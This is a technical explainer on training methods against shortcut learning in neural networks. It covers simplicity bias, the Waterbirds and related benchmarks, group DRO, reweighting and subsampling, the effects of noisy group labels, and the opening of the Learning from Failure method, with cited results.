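# Training methods that make neural networks use more than the simplest predictive cue

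## What goes wrong when a network uses only the simplest cue?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs a label. Engineers train it by running thousands of labeled examples through it and using gradient descent to adjust its weights after each batch in the direction that lowers the error. The standard goal is to minimize the average loss over the training examples, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). ERM doesn't restrict which patterns in the picture the network uses to predict the label. Any pattern that accompanies the label in the training set lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with the task.

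A network that uses only the simplest cue makes errors when that cue stops predicting the right answer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks trained to recognize pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital. The cue still works on new scans from the same hospitals, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem, but the cue is useless at a hospital with different tokens.

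### The Waterbirds images

Most research on this problem uses a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

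The bird is the **core feature**, the input pattern that defines the task and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. The background is a **spurious feature**, or shortcut: it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. A **group** is a subset of the data defined by a label together with a value of the spurious feature. Waterbirds has four of them, with these numbers of training images:

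| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water are the **minority groups**, small groups in which the spurious feature predicts the wrong label.

Some papers assign the group sizes to the wrong groups. The table follows Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, and agrees with Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset and list the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land. But an earlier paper by three of the same four researchers (Kirichenko and colleagues) prints the four sizes next to a list that begins with waterbirds on water, which would make the smallest group landbirds on water. A table in *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) swaps the bird types in the same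 way, and *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) gives waterbirds as 76.8% of the images when they are about 23%. Readers comparing per-group results across papers should check the order of the groups first.

This failure barely shows in average accuracy. A classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and wrong on every minority image. Researchers therefore report **worst-group accuracy**, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM, it reached 97.3% on average (weighting the groups as in the training set) and 60.0% on its worst group, compared with 50% for random guessing.

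In that experiment, the same network classified 100% of the training images correctly in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land. It presumably fit these exceptions by memorizing them, and what it learned from them did not carry over to new waterbirds on land.

### Simplicity bias

The usual explanation for why a network relies on the background instead of the bird is **simplicity bias**, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest predictive pattern and neglect equally predictive complex ones. The experiments most often cited as evidence for it are in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The paper defines a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy available from that feature alone.

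Suppose each example has one coordinate, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones. A single threshold separates the two classes. If the classes instead alternate along the line in five bands, a perfect classifier needs four thresholds, so the feature counts as more complex. Shah and colleagues call this arrangement a 5-slab.

Their best-known experiment applies the idea to images. Each image has a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a small photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. In one class a zero sits above a car, and in the other a one sits above a truck, so either half is enough to determine the label. Telling a zero from a one is close to a linear problem, unlike telling a car from a truck. The researchers trained four standard architectures on 50,000 of these images, and all four reached 100% accuracy.

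The researchers then checked which half of the image the networks used by replacing one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly drawn image, breaking that half's link to the label. When they randomized the digits, the networks' output scores no longer separated the classes at all. When they randomized the photographs, the scores stayed essentially the same, so the networks' outputs did not depend on the photograph.

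The photographs were learnable too, since one of the architectures, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% with only the CIFAR half. But that is below 100%, so the networks could have favored the digit because it was more accurate, not just because it was simpler. Shah and colleagues separated these explanations with synthetic data. They gave networks one simple coordinate that could predict the label only 95% of the time, along with many 7-slab coordinates that each predicted it perfectly. The networks used only the simple coordinate and reached about 95% test accuracy. When the researchers removed that coordinate, the same networks learned the slabs and reached 100%. A search over learning rates, batch sizes, momentum and weight decay did not change the result. In another run, the network relied on a single simple coordinate over 249 complex ones. The researchers also proved that in a small network with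 one hidden layer, gradient descent gives the linear coordinate a large weight and leaves the weight on a 3-slab coordinate near its starting value.

Two well-known remedies did not make the networks use complex features. The first was an ordinary ensemble, in which several networks are trained independently and their predictions are averaged. On these datasets every member relied on the simplest feature, so the ensemble did too, and it remained invariant to all the complex ones. This result is why later ensemble methods add an explicit term to the loss to make the members differ. The second remedy was adversarial training, in which the network trains on inputs that an attacker has slightly perturbed to cause mistakes. It made the networks somewhat more robust by getting them to combine several simple features, but they still used no complex ones.

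The definition works well for toy data, where a researcher has constructed the coordinates. It is much harder to apply to a photograph, where nobody can point to "the bird coordinate" and count the pieces of its boundary. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, observe that the early demonstrations used semi-synthetic datasets because the field had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real spurious features tend to be the simple ones. This seems plausible for Waterbirds, since a forest fills most of the frame and a bird has to be recognized by its shape, but it is an interpretation rather than a measured result.

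### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

**Underspecification** is the situation in which several different decision rules fit the training data equally well. Simplicity bias explains which of these rules a network learns, but removing the bias would still leave several that fit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a whole training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors with similar accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. In the paper's experiments, such predictors, sometimes differing only in the random seed, behaved differently on stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records.

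A shortcut failure is called structural when the shortcut adds real information and the most accurate predictor on the training distribution has to use it. One example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgment, which may rest partly on things the photograph doesn't show, so ignoring them reduces accuracy on the training data. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, a network could ignore the shortcut without losing accuracy on the training data.

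Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, describe a training set in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the ground both classify every training image correctly. More images of the same kind would not distinguish the two rules, but a single labeled picture of a cow in the desert would. Lee and colleagues call each such rule a **hypothesis** and in practice represent it by a separate output head on a shared network.

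It is tempting to think that a clever enough algorithm could work out the right cue from the training data alone. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that it cannot, with an example small enough to check by hand. Each data point has a binary label and two binary cues, say the shape of a digit and its color. The data come from two sources in equal parts, but nobody has recorded which point came from which source. Now take two accounts of how the data arose:

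- Shape is the core feature. It agrees with the label 75% of the time in both sources. Color agrees 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
- Color is the core feature. It agrees with the label 85% of the time in both sources. Shape agrees 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

The two accounts produce exactly the same data when the sources are pooled. Both cues are right in 63.75% of cases (0.75 × 0.85), only shape is right in 11.25%, only color is right in 21.25%, and neither is right in 3.75%. A learner that receives only inputs and labels must return the same answer under both accounts, so under one of them it relies on a cue that will fail.

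The researchers then built both versions as image datasets and ran existing algorithms on them. EIIL, which tries to infer the missing sources from the behavior of a model trained with ERM, reached 67.2% test accuracy when shape was the core feature and 17.8% when color was. Plain ERM reached 14.5% with shape as the core feature and 80.1% with color. Invariant risk minimization, which was given the source of each point, reached 66.4% and 84.7% because it could look for the cue whose reliability stayed constant across sources. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any data distribution produced by the kind of causal process they study, some other process produces the same distribution with different core and spurious features. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) repeats the conclusion in an analysis of shortcut removal.

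A method may get around this problem by making an assumption, for example that whatever a network learns first is the shortcut. EIIL does roughly this, so it did well when color, the easier cue, was spurious and badly when it was not. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but they are claims about the task that come from outside the training data, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state them openly.

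Waterbirds is not completely ambiguous, because 240 minority images in its training set contradict the background rule, so the bird rule fits better. But a network can reach the same training loss by following the background and memorizing the 240 exceptions. Nothing in the images marks these exceptions as informative. They could equally be labeling errors, which a good model should ignore.

### What the extra information looks like

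The methods differ a good deal in what they ask for, and a fair comparison has to keep track of it.

- **Group labels** on the training set. Somebody has to know the shortcut in advance and annotate every example with it.
- A **group-labeled validation set**. This is smaller, and researchers use it to choose hyperparameters, to decide when to stop training, or to refit part of the network.
- **Unlabeled target data**, meaning inputs without labels from the conditions in which the model will work, or from similar ones. Photographs of animals in deserts show where the animal rule and the ground rule part ways, though not which of them is correct.
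- **A few target labels**. If the candidates are few and the labeled examples are ones they disagree on, a handful can be enough.
- **Human inspection**. Software such as Grad-CAM draws a heatmap of the image regions that drive a prediction, and a person can reject the model whose heatmap covers the forest.

Other kinds include records of each example's source and copies of an image edited to change only the suspected shortcut.

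The validation set deserves suspicion because papers tend to mention it only in passing. *Just Train Twice* (2021) upweights the examples a first model got wrong. The method needs no group labels for training, but Lin and colleagues point out that its settings are tuned on a small annotated set. Such a set helps a lot on Waterbirds, where Izmailov and colleagues count 599 minority images in the validation set (133 waterbirds on land and 466 landbirds on water), compared with 240 in the entire training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set to make comparisons between methods more stable. They warn that in practice it would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder.

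Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evading the Simplicity Bias* that training can produce a collection of models that rely on different cues, and that outside information is not needed until someone chooses among them. An ordinary validation set from the training distribution cannot guide that choice, because a model that relies on the shortcut performs well on it.

### The benchmarks

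A small number of datasets recur throughout this literature.

| Benchmark | Task | Spurious feature | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 56 waterbirds on land, of 4,795 images |
| CelebA hair color | Blond or not | Gender | 1,387 blond men, of 162,770 images |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither | Negation words | 1,521 entailments with negation, of 206,175 pairs |
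| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of a demographic group | 12,731 toxic comments with no mention, of 269,038 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumor or not in a tissue image | Whatever differs between hospitals | No such groups; the test hospital is new |
| Joined images | Which of two classes | The simplest block, usually a digit | Set by the experimenter, often zero |
| UrbanCars | Type of car body | Background and a second object | Cars for which both shortcuts mislead |

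The shortcuts in these datasets vary a lot in strength. By the group sizes that Izmailov and colleagues list for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 98% of the men are not blond and about a quarter of the women are blond, so "man" is a very good cue for "not blond", but "woman" predicts little. In MultiNLI, about three quarters of the pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never*, *nothing*) are contradictions. The link is weak in CivilComments, where about 16% of the comments that mention one of eight demographic categories are toxic, against 8% of the others. This makes CivilComments a rather different test from Waterbirds, where the background predicts the correct label 95% of the time.

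CivilComments and Camelyon17 are both part of *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of realistic test problems. Camelyon17 has no minority groups. Its inputs are 96×96-pixel images of tissue, labeled by whether the central 32×32 pixels contain any tumor (*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, 2021). The slides come from five hospitals: three for training, one for validation and one for testing, with 302,436 training images (*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2022). The score is average accuracy at the unseen test hospital.

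The joined-image datasets are based on the MNIST–CIFAR images of Shah and colleagues. Kirichenko and colleagues use a family of them called Dominoes, in which the lower half may also be a garment from Fashion-MNIST or another digit, and the upper digit agrees with the label 95%, 99% or 100% of the time. Teney and colleagues combine four blocks in each image, one each from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers). All four blocks predict the label in training. Each of four test sets keeps one block informative and randomizes the other three, so accuracy on that set shows whether a model has learned to use the informative block. Their standard networks used the MNIST digit and scored no better than chance on the three test sets that randomized it.

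*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* introduced the UrbanCars dataset because real data rarely contain just one shortcut. Its 8,000 training images, 4,000 per class, are labeled with the car's body type, the background and an object beside the car. Researchers separately report a model's performance when only the background is misleading and when only the object is. These results show that training a model to ignore one shortcut makes it rely more on the other, an effect that benchmarks with a single shortcut cannot reveal.

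Several of these datasets also come in a version with **complete correlation**, in which the spurious feature predicts every training label and no minority examples exist. This is the cow-and-camel case, and it is much harder than the standard benchmarks. A rule that uses only the shortcut reaches zero training loss without memorizing anything, and a method that gives minority examples more weight has none to work with. Kirichenko and colleagues generated their own Waterbirds variants and measured a worst-group accuracy for ERM of 73.8% when the usual 5% of training examples were minority examples, and 38.4% when none were.

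### Never learned, or learned and ignored?

A network that misclassifies waterbirds in a forest may be failing for either of two reasons, which need different fixes. The network has two parts: a **feature extractor**, which turns the image into a vector of numbers, and a **last layer**, a linear function that turns that vector into a prediction. The extractor may never have learned to represent the bird. In that case, no change to the last layer can help, and the whole network has to be trained differently so that it learns more features. Alternatively, the vector may represent the bird, but the last layer gives it too little weight compared with the background. Training the extractor, which takes most of the compute, has then already succeeded, and refitting only the last layer on balanced data should fix most of the problem.

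The randomization test of Shah and colleagues can't show whether the extractor failed to represent the core feature or the last layer underweighted it, because the test uses only the network's final output. If the extractor represented trucks well but the last layer multiplied that information by zero, randomizing the photographs would still leave the scores unchanged. To distinguish the two faults, one has to freeze the extractor, fit a new linear classifier on its vectors using data in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label, and measure how well that classifier recovers the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues did this and concluded that underweighting is more common, with the completely correlated MNIST–CIFAR images as the main exception among their tests. The answer may also depend on the network's initial weights. Waterbirds experiments usually start with a network already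 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and such a network may already represent some features of birds.

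## What can be gained when the shortcut is labeled in the training data?

If someone records the background of every Waterbirds training image as well as the kind of bird, each image can be labeled as belonging to one of four groups. An engineer can then compute the training loss separately for each group and give the small groups more weight. The trained network still receives only the image. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that methods with access to such labels often serve as the upper bound for methods without them.

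### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

The best-known method of this kind is **group distributionally robust optimization** (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. Distributionally robust optimization looks for the model with the lowest loss under the worst of a set of possible test distributions. In group DRO, that set contains every mixture of the training groups. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. The objective is therefore:

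minimize over θ the value of max over g of L_g(θ)

θ is the network's weights, and L_g is the average training loss on group g. The 56 waterbirds on land carry only about 1% of the weight in the average that ERM minimizes.

To solve this, the training algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to 1, and alternates between two updates:

1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, then divide all the weights by their sum.
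2. Take a gradient step on the network, with each example's gradient multiplied by the weight of its group.

If two groups have equal weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.1 and 2.0, a step size of 0.5 multiplies their weights by exp(0.05) ≈ 1.05 and exp(1) ≈ 2.72, giving 0.526 and 1.359. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of about 0.28 and 0.72. If the losses stayed the same, a second step would give 0.13 and 0.87. In practice, the network now trains mostly on the second group, so that group's loss falls, and the weights stop shifting once the two losses are equal. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest loss at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. The gradual version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

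Group DRO changes the example weights during training, and fixed weights cannot always replace it. When the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters, some fixed set of example weights leads to the same solution as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues give a small counterexample showing that this can fail when the loss is non-convex, as it is for neural networks. Even when suitable fixed weights exist, finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first.

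### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM using a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT, a pretrained language model, on MultiNLI. They first trained with the usual settings until the networks fit the training data almost perfectly. They then repeated the comparison with two kinds of strong regularization, which prevents a perfect fit. The first was a strong L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They raised that multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping, with one pass through Waterbirds instead of 300, one through CelebA instead of 50, and three through MultiNLI instead of 20. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

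| Dataset | Regularization | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
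| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard settings, group DRO gained nothing over ERM on CelebA, 0.7 points on MultiNLI and almost 17 points on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly with these settings, but the Waterbirds result doesn't fit that description. With strong regularization, group DRO gained far more, between 12 and 79 points over ERM with the same regularization. The largest of these differences overstate its benefit, because strong regularization made ERM much worse on the image datasets than it was with standard settings. Average test accuracy fell by at most about 3 points.

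A network that classifies every training image correctly and confidently has a loss near zero in each of the four groups. Its average loss and worst-group loss are therefore both near zero, so group DRO has almost nothing left to correct, even though the network still makes errors on new images.

A regularized network can't fit every training example, so the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under the strong L2 penalty on Waterbirds, ERM misclassified most of the training examples in its worst group, while group DRO classified 97.5% of its worst group correctly. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO kept most of that advantage on new images.

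The gap was still 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value on the validation set, this adds 0.27 to the loss of waterbirds on land, the smallest group, and 0.03 to that of landbirds on land, the largest, so training has to push the small group's loss lower. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

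Izmailov and colleagues later found that group DRO does all this without learning better features than ERM.

### Reweighting and the size of the network

A simpler use of group labels is to divide each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that all groups contribute equally. A waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. But multiplying a loss near zero by 62 still leaves it near zero, so plain reweighting has the same problem.

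The result is exact for logistic regression, and *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) builds on it. Once a linear classifier separates the training data, gradient descent lowers the loss further by moving toward the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training points. Multiplying a point's loss by a weight doesn't move the point, so the final boundary is the same whatever the weights.

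Neural networks behave in much the same way. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton tried weight ratios between 256:1 and 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but for most ratios it disappeared after enough passes through the data. An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common regularizer, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reran these experiments and reached consistent conclusions. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the theory to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO, and *Contextures* (2025) restates the result that the final models are too similar to ERM's to improve on it. These theorems describe the limit of long training under idealized conditions, so they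 don't rule out gains like the one on Waterbirds.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis explain the early effect in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026). They trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network distinguished the two common digits by step 40, separated common from rare digits by step 150, and distinguished the two rare digits only at step 183. With reweighting, it learned all these distinctions at a similar pace, by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the network learns to distinguish common classes from each other about √R times faster than rare ones, where R is the ratio of the class sizes. Reweighting removes this difference in speed, but both versions end at the same solution. Their experiment has rare classes but no shortcut, so it supports the general account of reweighting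 more than any prediction about Waterbirds.

If a perfect fit is the problem, it should be worse in larger networks. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by training networks of different widths on CelebA with the reweighted loss. The narrowest network misclassified 12.4% of its worst training group and 25.6% of its worst test group. As width grew, training error fell to zero and worst-group test error rose above 60%, although average test error improved. On Waterbirds, they varied the number of random features given to a linear classifier. The best classifier used 90 features and had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for classifiers large enough to fit every training image. Models trained with ERM did badly on the worst group at every size, so small size alone did not help.

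Their explanation is that large models tend toward solutions that require memorizing few examples. A network that follows the background in Waterbirds has to memorize the 240 minority images. A network that follows the bird has to memorize every image in which it can't recognize the bird well enough. If that were 10% of the images, it would have to memorize about 480, so a large model would tend to follow the background instead.

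In simulations with 3,000 data points, large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the majority was large and the spurious feature was less noisy than the core feature. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones. They also proved a version of the result for a linear model that can use added noise features to memorize training examples. When the groups are extremely imbalanced, this model's worst-group error is at least two thirds with enough noise features, but below a quarter with none.

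### Discarding most of the majority

If the memorization account is right, group subsampling should help. This method randomly deletes examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. On Waterbirds it leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all. A model that follows the background must now memorize 112 of them, while one that follows the bird would have to memorize about 22 if the bird were again unrecognizable in 10% of the images. Unlike weighting examples, deleting them changes which solution requires the least memorization and can remove the points that fix the largest-margin boundary.

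Subsampling discards more than 95% of Waterbirds, including 3,442 of the 3,498 landbirds on land, and all but 3.4% of CelebA. The network therefore can't learn from the variety of landbirds or faces in the discarded images. Yet a large network that Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the subsampled CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022), Chaudhuri and colleagues give another reason why subsampling helps. When the data have heavy tails, a large group contains more extreme points than a small one, and these distort a largest-margin boundary in a way that raises the small group's error. Making the groups equal in size removes the distortion.

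In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared these simple methods with group DRO on four benchmarks. They tried 50 random hyperparameter settings per method and dataset, ran each setting five times, and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They reweighted by sampling each group equally often, which has the same aim as multiplying the losses. They also tested a version that balances only the classes, such as blond and not blond, and needs no group labels in training.

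| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Without that dataset, subsampling averages 82.2% and the other two group methods 81.3% each. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that full balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, where only about 7% of the pairs contain a negation word and a classifier has to learn other cues anyway. Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern on MultiNLI, where reweighting reached 64.8%, ERM 66.4% and group DRO 77.7%.

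In the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, tuned group DRO beat tuned ERM on Waterbirds by 91.4% to 63.7%. In the table here, from Idrissi and colleagues, the difference is 1.6 points, mainly because ERM does much better. Both teams tuned on worst-group validation accuracy, but Idrissi and colleagues also searched over learning rates and batch sizes, which probably explains part of the change. The 28-point gain for group DRO in the earlier comparison is therefore partly due to a weak ERM baseline.

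Idrissi and colleagues also used group labels to choose the model, even for ERM. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it. Subsampling was also the least sensitive to regularization. Without early stopping and with only a weak L2 penalty, it lost 1.5 points, while group DRO lost 10.3 and group reweighting 12. It also ran about seven times faster than group DRO. Subsampling is the sensible method to try first when group labels are available and the shortcut is as dominant as the one in Waterbirds.

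Balancing the groups exactly may not be best, however. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learned a separate weight for each example and found that the weights that produced better models did not necessarily add up to the same total for each group.

### When there are no minority examples

Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling all change how much the existing examples count. When the shortcut and the class label are perfectly correlated, none of them can work, because the minority groups have no examples. On a fully correlated version of Waterbirds, group DRO would minimize the larger of the two remaining groups' losses, but a rule that uses only the background has zero loss on both. Subsampling can make the two groups equal in size, but the background still predicts every label. The group labels add no information either, because the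 background label repeats the class label.

Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from CivilComments, leaving only toxic comments that mentioned a protected identity and non-toxic comments that mentioned none. A model trained on these comments with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4%, far below chance. Group-supervised training could not have improved on this without minority examples from another source.

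### What the labels cost, and what happens when they are wrong

Group labels are harder to obtain outside the standard benchmarks. Sagawa and colleagues pasted in the Waterbirds backgrounds themselves, found negation in MultiNLI by searching for four words, and used the gender annotations that came with CelebA. In other datasets, someone has to inspect each example, and *FairDropout* (2025) calls this prohibitively costly for large datasets because it takes task-specific expertise. When Alloula and colleagues wanted to treat pacemakers as a shortcut in the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert, they had pacemaker annotations for only 4,862 images.

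Researchers can reduce labeling by annotating a few examples and estimating the labels for the rest. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) gives each training example a probability of belonging to each group instead of a definite label. With group labels on 5% of the Waterbirds validation set, about 60 images, this method beat Just Train Twice by 13.2 points in worst-group accuracy.

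Both estimated and human labels contain errors, which do the most harm when the minority is small. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the effect in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. Suppose each of two minority groups makes up 2.5% of the data, each of two majority groups makes up 47.5%, and 10% of the background labels are flipped at random. Correctly labeled minority examples then make up 2.25% of the data per group, but majority examples mislabeled as minority make up 4.75%, so about two thirds of the examples in each group labeled as minority are from the majority. Balancing the groups by these labels gives each true minority group a share of about 8% instead of 25%. If each minority group had started at 6.25%, the same error rate would have left it with about 14%.

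Stromberg and colleagues proved, for a simplified linear model, that the benefit of both subsampling and reweighting shrinks steadily as the share of wrong labels rises, and vanishes at 50%. They also measured the effect on real data by refitting only the last layer of a trained network, a setting where weights have been effective even in large models (*Thumb on the Scale*, 2025). On CelebA, 20% wrong labels lowered the worst-group accuracy of reweighting from 86.1% to 78.7%, still far above the 44.3% from refitting without balancing. On MultiNLI, 10% wrong labels removed nearly all of the gain, lowering accuracy from 74.3% to 66.2%, compared with 65.4% without balancing. Wrong labels had almost no effect on Waterbirds because its validation set, which they used for refitting, is already balanced.

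Accurate labels for the wrong attribute can be worse than noisy labels for the right one. Alloula and colleagues based their experiments on a real case in which a diagnostic model was more accurate for one sex, and balancing the data by sex did not help. The model was relying on chest drains and ECG wires, which appeared in different proportions among men and women. They built four datasets with this structure. In the X-ray version, the presence of a pacemaker matches the diagnosis in 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, so relying on the pacemaker causes a disparity in accuracy between the sexes. They trained models with group DRO and group resampling, using 15 ways of defining the groups, and measured accuracy on whichever sex (or its counterpart in the other datasets) did worse.

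Averaged over the four datasets and both methods, that accuracy was 70.5% for ERM and 69.4% with groups defined by sex, a difference within the noise. Grouping by both pacemaker and diagnosis raised it to 77.9%, and adding sex raised it to 79.2%. Grouping by pacemaker alone gave only 69.6%. Balancing the number of patients with and without pacemakers leaves pacemaker and diagnosis correlated, so the groups have to combine the shortcut with the label. When the researchers corrupted half of the pacemaker and diagnosis annotations, accuracy was still 74.1%, higher than with perfect labels for sex.

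Grouping by sex or its counterpart reduced overall performance on unbiased test data in 10 of 16 experiments in a broader comparison that included two other kinds of method. Zhou and colleagues had warned of this in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (2021), where group DRO failed because the groups mixed examples that followed the shortcut with ones that contradicted it.

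Labels for an attribute closely related to the shortcut can still help. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with labels for wearing lipstick and for four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained on these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the gender labels. ERM reached 37.8%. Lipstick separates most of the men from the women, whereas sex in the X-ray example is a poor predictor of who has a pacemaker. Alloula and colleagues advise against using these methods when it is unknown whether the available attributes are related to the bias.

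## Can a model's own mistakes replace the labels?

Without background labels, a network's mistakes can help find the 240 minority images in Waterbirds, because a classifier that used only the background would get exactly those wrong. Real networks behave much like this classifier early in training, because they fit the easy majority first and memorize the exceptions later. Several methods therefore train one model to make these mistakes and train a second with more weight on the images the first got wrong.

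In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognize digits in Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own color. When color matched digit in 99% of the training images, the network reached only 50.3% accuracy on test images where the two were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for the same network trained on unbiased data. They then trained the network to name the color instead, with the digit as the shortcut. Accuracy was 99.97%, so the correlation did harm only when the shortcut was easier to learn than the feature the network was meant to use. When the network learned to recognize digits from the biased data, its loss on images with the usual color fell quickly to near zero, while its loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

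### Training a deliberately biased network

The method that Nam and colleagues built on this trains two networks side by side. The first should follow the shortcut as closely as possible, and the second is the one the engineer keeps. Each batch of images goes through three steps:

1. The biased network takes a gradient step on a modified loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient equals that of the usual loss multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.5, an image with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual gradient, and one with p = 0.1 keeps 32%. The network therefore learns mostly from images it already classifies correctly.
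2. Each image gets the weight L_B / (L_B + L_D), where L_B is its ordinary loss under the biased network and L_D its loss under the second network.
3. The second network takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Suppose the second network has a loss of 0.5 on each of two waterbirds, one over water and one over land. If the biased network's losses on them are 0.05 and 3.0, their weights are 0.09 and 0.86, so the waterbird on land counts more than nine times as much.

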